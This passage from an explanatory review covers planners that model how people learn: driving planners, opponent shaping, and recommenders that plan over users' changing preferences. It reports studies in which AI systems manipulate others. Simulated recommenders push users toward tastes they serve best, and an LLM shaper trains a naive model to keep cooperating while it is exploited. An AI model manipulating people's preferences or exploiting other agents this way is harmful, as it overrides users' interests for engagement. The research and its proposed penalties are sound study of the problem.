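A robot that plans for one morning at a time picks the wall side and earns 1 point. This leaves the window side free, so the nurse takes it again the next day, and after ten mornings the robot has 10 points. A robot that has learned the nurse's rule takes the window side on the first morning and earns nothing. The nurse then takes the wall side from the second morning on, and the robot earns 2 points on each of the remaining nine mornings, or 18 in all.

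The driving games described above could not find the better solution because they don't model how one encounter can change the person's behavior in the next. LILI and RILI can find it if the rule holds. If the nurse gets tired of giving way and keeps to the window side from the sixth morning, a robot that relies on the old rule will keep predicting the wall side. It earns 8 points in the first five mornings and nothing afterwards, which is worse than the robot that planned only for the same day.

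LILI and RILI are therefore open to the criticism that Sagheb and colleagues make of other hidden-state models, which is that the rule for how the person changes stays fixed. Sagheb and colleagues also argue that LILI, RILI and the driving games are special cases of their own framework.

### Limited time and one-off encounters

One defence of planning only for the next response is that a car has very little time to decide. The computation needed to solve the strategic game is proportional to the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions the car can take, the number the human can take, and the number of steps. It also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so Fisac and colleagues considered only two. Even with two, they would need a separate table for each kind of road situation. They expect hardware to help, since a computer can update every cell of a table at the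 same time.

Planners use the follower assumption partly because of this limit, and over a half-second span its errors may do less harm than a slower planner would.

Computation is a weaker reason for ignoring lasting effects, however, because a planner can account for them without simulating months of steering. In the example of the ten encounters, the planner only had to track whether the driver was yielding and choose between two actions each time. Fisac and colleagues make a similar simplification by summarising five seconds of traffic in a few numbers. Finding out how real drivers change is a harder problem than the computation.

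The other defence is that many encounters happen only once. A driver who lets a car merge on a motorway may never see it again. What the driver learns from the merge then has no effect on the car's later rewards, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring it. Sagheb and colleagues accept that existing methods work in one-off encounters and in the first few of a series, but find that the influence fades with repetition.

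But if a company runs the same planner in thousands of cars, a commuter could meet that planner every day without meeting the same car twice. Sagheb and colleagues cite evidence that, as autonomous vehicles become more common, people form new expectations about how closely they can follow other vehicles. The defence that encounters are one-off is therefore strongest when such cars are rare, and weakens as a fleet grows. It also covers only the car's own reward, not the effects on other road users who meet the driver later.

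### Interactive driving planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent research treats planning for the driver's next response as an established method and compares newer methods with it. Sagheb and colleagues (2025) count the planners of Sadigh and of Fisac among the leading approaches to influence, and Mun and colleagues (2026) also used a leader–follower planner for comparison. Researchers have relaxed the original assumptions in several ways. Some planners let the leader and follower swap roles during an encounter, which partly answers the objection to treating the person as a pure follower. Others use game theory to steer people towards safer outcomes, or learn how a person's hidden strategy changes within a single interaction.

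Much of the evidence about human drivers still comes from simulators. In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, 20 participants drove a simulated car. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used virtual reality to study how people interact at intersections with an autonomous car whose driving depends on theirs. It covered four scenarios in a setting meant to feel close to natural driving. Sadigh claimed in 2020 that planning for drivers' responses makes cars more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Simulator studies can test the first two claims fairly directly, but safety is harder to test because participants know that a collision can't hurt them.

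## The case for planning over how the person changes

Once a driver has learned to speed past merging cars, a planner that predicts braking keeps making the same mistake. Sagheb and colleagues address this by including the driver's learning in the planning problem. Their car scores a merge by both the driver's immediate reaction and how the driver is likely to respond in later encounters.

### A rule that changes the rule

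As described earlier, their model gives the person a strategy *z* and a set of parameters φ that govern how the strategy changes. A step can be a single moment or a whole encounter, and at each step the model works out:

- the person's action, *h* = π(*s*, *z*);
- the next strategy, *z*′ = *g*_short(*s*, *a*, *h*, *z*, φ);
- the next parameters, φ′ = *g*_long(*s*, *a*, *h*, φ).

Here *s* is the physical situation, *a* is the robot's action, and π is the robot's estimate of how the person acts under a given strategy.

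Suppose a commuter starts with a φ that amounts to "if the car cuts in, drive defensively". The car merges, *g*_short moves *z* from aggressive to defensive, and the commuter brakes next time. After some weeks, *g*_long replaces φ with "if the car cuts in, drive aggressively". The same merge now moves *z* toward aggressive. A planner that runs this model forward can predict the reversal and skip some early merges to delay it.

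### Planning with part of the state hidden

Sagheb and colleagues then combine everything into one state, *x* = (*s*, *z*, φ). The car can observe *s* and the driver's last action, but not *z* or φ, so the problem is a *mixed-observability* Markov decision process. If the car could observe the whole state, it would be an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. This formulation treats the driver as part of the environment that the car acts on, whereas the leader–follower planners treat the driver as a second player in a game.

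The car keeps a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible combination of hidden values. In an invented example, the car starts with a 30% probability that the driver's rule is "accelerate when the car merges" and a 70% probability that it is "brake when the car merges". A driver with the braking rule brakes 90% of the time, and one with the accelerating rule brakes 20% of the time. If the car merges and the driver brakes, the probability of the accelerating rule falls from 30% to about 9% by Bayes' rule.

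A planner with a fixed φ would leave the probability at 9%. But the merge may have changed the driver. If each merge converts a braking driver with probability 0.1, the car has to add a tenth of the remaining 91%, which brings the probability back up to about 18%. If the driver had accelerated instead, the probability would have been 77% after the first stage and 80% after the second. So a merge can earn reward, give the car information about the driver, and change the driver, and the planner has to weigh all three.

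An exact solution would consider every belief the car might come to hold, which is rarely practical. Sagheb and colleagues use POMCPOW, a sampling solver by Sunberg and Kochenderfer. It draws a possible driver from the car's current belief. In the example, about 180 of every 1,000 draws would have the accelerating rule. The solver then simulates a sequence of actions and reactions with that driver and records the total reward. Over many simulations, it builds a tree of possible futures, mostly trying actions that have scored well but still testing others.

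Steering and speed vary continuously, so two simulations almost never produce the same observation, and a simple tree would add a new branch for nearly every simulation. POMCPOW limits how fast it adds branches and weights the sampled drivers in each branch by how likely each one is to produce that branch's observation. The car carries out the best first action, updates its belief and plans again.

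### Earlier methods as simplifications

Sagheb and colleagues call the framework "unified" because they can derive earlier planners from it. They get the leader–follower game by dropping φ and setting *z* equal to the car's own future plan, which they assume the driver knows. Nothing about the driver is then hidden, and the problem becomes the nested optimisation described earlier.

Sagheb and colleagues derive hidden-strategy methods such as LILI and RILI by holding φ constant, replacing the belief with a single best guess, and planning as if all hidden facts will be revealed at the next step. A planner built this way never acts just to find out what a person is like, because it assumes it will learn that anyway. They group Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model of changing reward functions with these methods because it also has a fixed rule for how the person changes.

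| Method | What *z* stands for | What happens to φ | How it treats hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader–follower game | The robot's own plan | Absent | Nothing is hidden |
| Hidden-strategy methods | The person's strategy | Stays constant | One best guess, certain at the next step |
| Full framework | The person's strategy | Changes with the robot's actions | A belief, updated at every step |

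Deriving the leader–follower game from the full framework adds an assumption as well as removing one, so "simplification" describes it only loosely. Sagheb and colleagues have to let the driver see the robot's future actions, whereas people in the full framework observe only what the robot has already done.

### Whether φ is only more hidden state

The mathematics does not require *z* and φ to be separate. A designer could join them into one longer hidden state, *y* = (*z*, φ), and merge *g*_short and *g*_long into a single fixed rule. A hidden-strategy method that used *y* in place of *z* could then make the same predictions. Sagheb and colleagues do much the same when they combine *s*, *z* and φ into *x*.

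The paper's simulated driver becomes assertive after more than three merges in six encounters. The rule *g*_long uses only current values, so to predict this driver exactly, φ must store which of the last six encounters included a merge. That gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns, each combined with one of two current roles, for up to 128 values. A fixed rule over these values would predict the driver perfectly. If φ records only the driver's current role, the model can't predict exactly when the role will switch.

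The objection to earlier methods is therefore that their hidden state leaves too much out, which a designer could fix without adding φ as a separate layer. Separating a driver's strategy from the rule may still let a model learn from less data, because the strategy shows in every encounter while the rule rarely changes. To test that, researchers would have to compare the split model with one that has a single hidden state but the same memory and solver.

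### Tests on simulated people

In a highway simulation, Sagheb and colleagues paired the full planner and the leader–follower planner with this switching driver for 100 encounters. The car's aim was to slow the driver down without a crash. With the full planner, the driver made less progress along the lane (*t*(99) = −10.73), the cars collided less often (*t*(99) = −16.01) and the car earned more reward (*t*(99) = 14.42), all with *p* < 0.001.

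However, the simulated driver matched the full planner's assumptions. The driver had two modes, responding to the car or moving first, and the planner's φ represented exactly those two. The leader–follower planner included only one of them. The simulation confirms that a planner does better when its model includes the change that actually happens, but it can't show how well the planner would cope with a driver who changes in a way its designers hadn't listed.

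A second set of simulations compared the full planner with a later hidden-strategy method by Parekh and Losey. It covered three tasks, each with 50 simulated people and 100 encounters per person:

- A pursuer tried to catch a person who moved around a circle. The full planner learned to trap the person at the top.
- A car tried to pass a driver who kept changing lanes. The full planner more often got the driver to stay out of its way.
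- A robot arm earned reward for reaching towards the same object as the person. The hidden-strategy method cycled through the three objects, while the full planner led the person to pick its preferred one more often.

The full planner influenced people significantly more often in all three tasks (*t*(49) = −6.54, −10.93 and −4.41, all *p* < 0.001). Sagheb and colleagues explain that the hidden-strategy method had to relearn the person's pattern whenever the underlying rules shifted. They gave both methods the positions of the person and the robot, which often revealed *z*, so the main difficulty was learning how *z* would change. But the methods also differed in their solvers and in whether they kept a belief or a single guess, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from φ.

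### Making the robot harder to predict

Before the full framework, the same group tried a simpler idea in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022). They reasoned that people get around a robot once they can anticipate it, so a less predictable robot should keep its influence longer. They proposed three changes to the leader–follower planner.

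With *noise*, the car computes its usual plan and adds a random amount to each action, within limits meant to prevent crashes. With *state entropy*, its reward includes a bonus for driving differently from before. Entropy measures how spread out a set of possibilities is, and the planner estimates it from the distance between a new trajectory and the most similar one on record.

*Belief entropy* concerns what the person thinks about the robot. The planner models a person who is trying to work out whether the robot really wants to avoid a collision, and who gives more weight to explanations that fit its past behaviour. It then maximises

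*R* + λ*H*(next belief)

where *R* is its ordinary reward, *H* is the entropy of the person's belief after this encounter, and λ sets how much uncertainty is worth. Suppose λ is 2. A plan that earns 10 points but leaves the person 90% sure of the robot's intentions has an entropy of 0.47 bits and scores 10.9. A plan that earns only 9.5 but leaves the person at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 11.5, so the robot picks the less revealing plan.

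They tested the three changes on five kinds of simulated driver. Two imitated real participants, one based on their first four encounters with a robot car and the other on their last four. The third followed the leader–follower model, the fourth expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and the fifth tried to infer whether the car would cooperate. Belief entropy held back all five kinds significantly more than the original planner or added noise did.

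Eleven people then took part in a study with a flying drone. Each walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. If the person insisted on going first, the drone had to back up. Each participant had 25 encounters with a leader–follower drone and 25 with a belief-entropy drone. The leader–follower drone always gave way at the same distance, while the belief-entropy drone in practice switched at random between giving way only when the person was very close and giving way from further off. The belief-entropy drone spent less time in reverse (*t*(327) = 13.02, *p* < 0.001).

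This is weaker evidence of lasting influence than it looks. Participants seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the leader–follower drone, but its reversing time did not increase significantly from the first eight encounters to the last eight (*t*(10) = −1.45, *p* = .09). That *p* value also appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .18. The main comparison has 327 degrees of freedom, although a paired test with one value per participant would have 10. Reversing time also depends partly on the drone's rule for giving way, so it measures people's behaviour only indirectly.

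The 2025 paper reports the same study but describes the drone's method as a "one-step" approximation of the full framework. In this version, *z* is what the person wants and φ is the person's estimate of what the robot wants. The planner allows for one future change in its belief, then assumes that everything hidden will become known. This reinterpretation is reasonable, but the study tested deliberate unpredictability, not the full planner. Whether a robot should keep people guessing about its willingness to avoid them is a separate question.

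### Twenty people in a driving simulator

Sagheb and colleagues tested the full planner with real people in a driving study, which followed the 36-encounter experiment in which a car lost its influence. Twenty participants drove a simulated car on a highway and at an intersection. In each setting, each participant had 30 encounters with a leader–follower car, 30 with a car that added noise to its actions, and 30 with the full planner, for a total of 180 across both settings. The order varied between participants. As before, the car gained by slowing the participants down, which lost them points.

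At first, all three cars could slow people down or get them to yield. By the end, participants had found ways around the leader–follower and noisy cars, but the full planner still held them back. In both settings, participants made less progress with the full planner than with either alternative, averaged over the encounters. The full planner had fewer collisions than both alternatives at the intersection and about as many as the noisy car on the highway (*p* = 0.87).

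The statistics overstate how certain these results are. The tests for lane progress, reward and collisions have 599 degrees of freedom, one fewer than 20 people times 30 encounters, so they appear to treat each encounter as independent, even though one person's encounters tend to be similar. If the differences between cars correlated at 0.3 within each person, the 600 encounters would provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. The *F* value for highway progress would then fall from 97.7 to roughly 10, which is still significant with 20 people, but the value for highway reward would fall from 21.0 to roughly 2 and no longer be significant.

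The survey answers don't have this problem, because the analysis counted each participant once. Participants found the full planner's car harder to predict than the others (*F*(1, 19) = 11.0, *p* < .01) and felt they had to change their driving more (*F*(1, 19) = 8.0, *p* < .05).

But the survey raises the possibility that the car kept its influence simply because drivers couldn't learn its habits, rather than because it planned around how they change. The results for the noisy car show that small random movements aren't enough to explain the effect. Varied but deliberate behaviour, like that of the belief-entropy drone, still might be, and the driving study didn't test it. Testing a car with belief entropy but no model of φ would help to separate the two explanations.

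These experiments also involve only one robot and one person at a time. With several people, the planner needs a *z* and a φ for each. If one driver has 128 possible hidden states, two have 16,384 combinations and three have about 2.1 million. Sagheb and colleagues say that designers could simplify the problem, but that it isn't yet clear which simplifications would work. This limitation matters most for a fleet of cars that meets many commuters every day.

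### Shaping another program's learning

Researchers have studied the same idea in programs that learn from interacting with each other, where it is called *opponent shaping*. One agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns, though the "opponent" can be a partner. Shaping is easier to study in programs because the experimenter knows exactly how the other program learns, whereas a planner for human drivers has to guess *g*_long.

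Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. They compare it with a *naive learner*, which repeatedly adjusts its own policy to increase its reward and treats the other agent as fixed. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for their expected rewards. A naive learner improves *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead improves

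*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step that a naive opponent would take, and η is the size of that step. Because the step depends on *V*₂, which in turn depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can adjust θ₁ to redirect what the opponent learns. When each policy is a single number, LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The last two factors are how much the first agent gains if θ₂ rises, and how strongly θ₁ pushes the opponent to raise it.

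Suppose two robots can help each other: the first gives an amount *x* and the second gives back *y*. Their rewards are *V*₁ = 3*y* − *x*²/2 and *V*₂ = *xy* − *y*²/2, so the second robot does best by returning exactly as much as it receives. A naive first robot considers only that giving lowers its own reward, so *x* falls to 0. For LOLA, the expression above is −*x* + 3η, so *x* settles at 3η. With η = 0.1, the first robot gives 0.3 and gets a reward of about 0.86. If it had planned for the second robot's eventual response, *y* = *x*, it would have given 3 and gotten 4.5. The leader–follower planners described earlier assume the driver has already found the best response, while LOLA looks only one small learning step ahead.

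### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each agent could base its choice on what both did in the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

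Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive learners.

They also mixed the types, and included a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent is using LOLA:

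| Pairing | Reward of the first agent | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, so shaping helps both sides in this game, although the shaper gains more. An agent facing LOLA has no reason to switch from LOLA to the second-order version, because its reward would fall from −1.04 to −1.17.

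These results rely on knowing the opponent's policy. In a harder game, two agents collected red and blue coins, and each lost points when the other took a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had direct access to each other's policies, and about 60% when they had to infer those policies from behaviour. An autonomous car also has to infer human drivers' policies from their behaviour, and it has far fewer encounters to learn from.

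LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. People can shape robots too. For example, a driver who blocks a merging self-driving car several times may be teaching it to stay in its lane.

### Planning for where learning ends up

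*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) argues that LOLA and LILI are still short-sighted, because LOLA accounts for only one or a few of the other agent's learning steps and LILI discounts future rewards. The paper's method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends entirely on the behaviour the agents eventually settle into.

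They call the setting an *active Markov game*. Its state includes every agent's current policy as well as the physical situation, and each agent has an update function that turns recent experience into a new policy. *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) defines a stable outcome for this setting as one in which no agent can raise its long-run average reward by changing either its policy or the way it learns. FURTHER can't observe other agents' policies, so it uses their actions to infer their policies and how they learn. The policies change while the update functions stay fixed, so this is another example of a fixed rule over a richer state.

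Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two agents want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The FURTHER agent plays against a simple learner that starts out choosing its own favourite. FURTHER sticks to its preferred option, earning nothing until the learner switches to it, and then earns 2 per round. The LILI agent often ends up choosing the learner's favourite.

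If settling earns 1 per round, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should hold out only if the learner will give in within 6 rounds. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 68 rounds. An agent that maximises its long-run average should hold out for as long as it takes, provided the learner eventually gives in. This makes sense for programs that play without end, but a commuter might move house before giving in. Kim and colleagues recognise that the average alone does not reflect how long the wait lasts, and their practical algorithm also counts rewards along the way.

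FURTHER also did better than LILI in a coordination game, in matching pennies and in a simulated battle with 25 agents on each side. In simulated sumo wrestling, it won 60.6% of its matches against LILI and 63.9% against a method that ignored its opponent's learning.

### Language models as shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) extended shaping to large language models. LOLA's calculations are impractical for such models, so their method, ShapeLLM, uses ordinary reinforcement learning on two timescales. The models play five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model updates after each episode, but the shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward. Its prompt includes the last result and a running count of earlier ones. The shaper can therefore learn which behaviour leads to favourable changes in the other model, without access to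 that model's parameters.

The experiments used copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive models ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. Against a shaper, the naive model earned 0.10 points per round while the shaper earned 3.96. The naive model would have done better by always defecting, but the shaper had trained it to keep cooperating while being exploited.

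The outcome depended on the shaper's incentives. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it did best under mutual cooperation, the naive model earned 2.86. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but either can take a smaller, safe reward alone, adding a shaper raised both models' average rewards from 1.30 to 3.96.

Giving one model a summary of the current episode, without training it across the other's updates, did not produce shaping. The study used one small model, simple two-choice games, and one-word moves, so it doesn't show whether larger models could shape each other in conversation. A naive model is also a poor substitute for a person, who may notice the exploitation and walk away.

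### Helping a person learn

Planning over how a person changes can also help the person. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) observe that people often misunderstand a robot and may, for example, underestimate its inertia. People correct their understanding as they watch the robot move, so its actions affect how quickly they learn.

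Tian and colleagues represent the person's current picture as a state and learning as a rule that updates it after each observation. They infer the rule from recordings of people learning, then include it in the robot's planning problem. To make this practical, they limit how complex the picture can be. The robot can then choose movements that help the person understand it sooner. Belief entropy uses a model of the same kind of learning to keep the person uncertain. Tian and colleagues report that influencing people's learning was possible and could help in real human–robot interaction, but they still call it an open problem.

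## The case for planning ahead but penalising changes in preference

Recommenders now plan ahead too, and on a far larger scale than robots. A third group of researchers accepts this planning but would penalise the recommender for the changes in preference it causes.

### From the next click to long-term value

A recommender that counts only the next click ignores whether the user comes back next week, which matters to platforms. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper about the image-sharing service Pinterest, describes user retention as a driver of growth and revenue.

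Facebook's notifications were an early case. The company has to decide whether to send or drop each one, and sending it may matter long after the user has seen it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Facebook replaced a system that couldn't account for this delayed value with one trained by reinforcement learning. Activity and what the company calls meaningful interactions both rose.

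More recent systems differ in how far ahead they plan. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, comparing a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a whole session with a greedy one that considered only the next response. The session-level recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of "long watches" by 15.81%, although a watch counted as long after 10 seconds. This report treats a session as a single encounter, so the session-level recommender planned further ahead but still didn't account for anything that happened after the user left.

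*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the video company Kuaishou that looks beyond a single session and values the whole relationship between a viewer and a video's author. In late 2024 the company tried it on 20% of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a retention gain of about this size with millions of additional active users, which is hard to follow, since 0.021% of a billion users is 210,000. Still, the comparison shows that a large platform considers even a gain this small worth having.

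Not every platform has made the change. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that deliberately optimises only the immediate response. A longer horizon makes it harder to tell what caused a later visit, and users' behaviour may shift in the meantime. Other Pinterest engineers predict long-term value from early signs, such as whether someone saves an image. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that this approach increased active users by 0.1% in a test with 24 million people.

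### Why a changed user can be worth more

Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues (2022) explain that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore gain by moving users toward the tastes it serves best.

Suppose a feed has two types of user. Browsers have broad tastes, while fans want political outrage. In each session, a browser clicks on 5 items in a mixed feed and 4 in an outrage feed. A fan clicks on 3 items in a mixed feed and 8 in an outrage feed. Each outrage session turns a browser into a fan with probability 0.2, and fans never turn back into browsers.

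A recommender that counts only the current session shows browsers the mixed feed, because 5 is more than 4. Over ten sessions it gets 50 clicks from each. If it showed outrage every time, a new user would remain a browser for (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/0.2 ≈ 4.46 of the ten sessions on average, and be a fan for the other 5.54. The total would be

4 × 4.46 + 8 × 5.54 ≈ 62.1 clicks

A recommender with a ten-session horizon and an accurate model of users therefore starts by showing outrage, even though it gets one fewer click per session until the user changes. After ten outrage sessions, about 89% of browsers have become fans. The reward function counts clicks and contains nothing about politics or what users used to like.

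Programs have learned this kind of strategy in simulation. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement-learning recommender learned to tamper with the preferences of simulated users, who became more polarised after seeing opposing political views. Sparr stresses that his own simulations, in which he rewarded recommenders for manipulating users, are not meant to prove that any platform does this now.

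### Estimating how preferences move

A designer has to predict a change in preference before penalising it. Carroll and colleagues want to make this prediction before a new recommender goes live, using records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users picked.

These records contain choices but no preferences. To connect the two, Carroll and colleagues assume a *choice model*, a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item. In theirs, the probability of picking an item grows exponentially with its value to the user, and also depends on how common that kind of item is in the list. They then train a neural network to read a user's history and output a probability for each preference the user might have next. The predicted choice is

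P(choice) = sum over preferences of P(choice given that preference) × P(that preference given the history)

Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability that a user now prefers politics and a 30% probability that they prefer sport. If, under the choice model, a user who prefers politics would pick a certain political video 80% of the time and one who prefers sport would pick it 30% of the time, the predicted probability of that pick is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change without being given a rule for it.

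The designer predicts the effect of a new recommender by running the network forward. The new recommender produces a list, the network simulates the user's pick, and the designer adds both to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each later step.

The method depends on an assumed choice model, which describes how users choose given their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that clicks can't reveal preferences without some such assumption. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but argue that earlier work on preference shifts assumed much more, because it specified the entire rule by which users' preferences change. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model, its estimates of preferences remained close to the best possible ones. A worse choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which a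 real platform could notice.

But two different sets of preferences can produce the same choices, and then no one can tell them apart from click data, however much there is. Carroll and colleagues also concede that by "preferences" they mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, which leaves out any wish to like different things.

### What would have happened without the recommender

Preferences change anyway, so the designer needs something to compare the forecast with. Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts", changes they are fairly willing to trust. The simpler one is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is *natural preference shift*, the way the user's tastes would have developed without the recommender.

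Ideally, this would be how a person would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so the method instead uses a user who receives random lists, which the same network can simulate.

Existing users are also difficult to model because earlier recommenders may already have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. In their tests, these counterfactual estimates were generally less accurate than forecasts of users' future preferences.

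The penalty compares the preferences a user has developed with the safe ones. For each item the user picks, the distance is the item's value under the developed preferences minus its value under the safe preferences. If a political video is worth 1.0 to the user now and would have been worth 0.8 without the recommender, the distance for that pick is 0.2. Because the measure counts only items the user picks, losing all interest in sport adds nothing to the distance if the user keeps choosing videos unrelated to sport.

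Subtracting the two distances from engagement, each with its own weight, turns out to be equivalent to maximising a weighted sum:

engagement now + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

All three terms judge the same picks. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight, so ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1.

In the example of the browsers and fans, suppose that browsers would have stayed browsers without the recommender. A browser then scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 per session with a mixed feed and 12 with an outrage feed. A fan's 8 clicks on outrage are worth only 4 to the browser that the fan used to be, so the fan scores 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. Showing outrage to a browser therefore loses 3 points and has a 0.2 chance of adding 1 point to every later session. With nine sessions left, the expected gain is 1.8 points, which is less than the 3 points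 lost, so the recommender keeps showing the mixed feed.

With a horizon of 17 sessions, however, the expected gain from the first outrage session is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the recommender goes back to making fans. To prevent this at every horizon, a designer would have to raise both weights to 1.5, and fans would then be worth no more than browsers. The right size for this kind of penalty depends on how far ahead the system looks.

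### Four recommenders in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against the true preferences only in simulation. They represented each user's taste and each kind of content as a direction on a circle. Users started with tastes near 130° and gradually adopted ones that suited the content they expected to see. They expected to see more of whatever was most common in the current list.

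The simulation also included an incentive to manipulate users. Those with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly than others, especially near 270°, so a recommender could serve them better. When shown random lists, users tended to drift toward 80°. A long-horizon recommender with no penalty instead drove them to around 270° and concentrated them there. A short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but much less.

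The table gives the average total engagement per user, judged by each of the three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

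The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, from users who had come to like what it showed them. The same items had negative value when judged by the preferences those users would naturally have developed. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences.

Its first place in the last column is only modest evidence in its favour, since the penalised recommenders were built to maximise that sum. A comparison with the short-sighted penalised recommender is more informative. That system had the same penalty but counted only its next step, and it protected users' earlier preferences less well. This is the best argument for combining a penalty with a long horizon, because a system can avoid a slow change only if it can predict it.

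The penalised recommender's engagement of 5.28 is about 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and about 8% below that of the unpenalised short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that regards a 0.021% gain in retention as a success is unlikely to accept it voluntarily. The loss on a real platform could be very different.

In those runs, the recommenders trained on the true simulated users. A platform would have to train on the learned model instead, so Carroll and colleagues tried that too. The penalised long-horizon recommender still did well, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model's estimates ranked the two correctly, and its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right, at 15.15. But its estimate for the unpenalised recommender, the one a platform would most need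 to detect, was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A likely reason is that a manipulative recommender leads users into histories unlike any in the training data.

These results come from simulated users, who had to pick something from every list and could never close the app. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users probably change in more complicated ways, and that a real setting may not reward manipulation as theirs did. They argue that the method learns from the kind of data platforms already have, and that a platform could gain confidence in it by checking how well it predicts behaviour. That check would not confirm that the method had correctly identified the preferences behind the behaviour. Their paper includes no trial with real users, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a literature review by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), still describes the method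 as a proposal. Whether real recommenders change what people want has to be judged on separate evidence.

### A recommender that changes users by accident

Lankireddy and colleagues study a recommender with no incentive to change anyone. It is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that recommends an item, observes the user's response and updates its estimate of what that user likes. It assumes the user's preferences are fixed, but each recommendation shifts them slightly toward the recommended item.

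Two things therefore change together. Let θ be the algorithm's estimate, ψ the user's actual preferences, and *w* the features of an item. At each step:

- the algorithm recommends each item with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *a* × (*w* · θ), where *w* · θ is the item's estimated value;
- the user's preferences move from ψ to ψ + β(*w* − ψ), where *w* now belongs to the recommended item;
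- the algorithm re-estimates θ from all the responses so far, as if they had come from an unchanging person.

The number *a* controls how strongly the algorithm favours its estimate of what the user likes. It recommends at random when *a* is zero (pure *exploration*) and nearly always shows the option it rates highest when *a* is high (*exploitation*). The pull β shrinks over time, because Lankireddy and colleagues assume that early experiences shape tastes more than later ones.

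They look for points where θ and ψ stop moving on average. At such a point, the estimate equals the user's preferences, and both equal the average item that the algorithm recommends to a user with those preferences.

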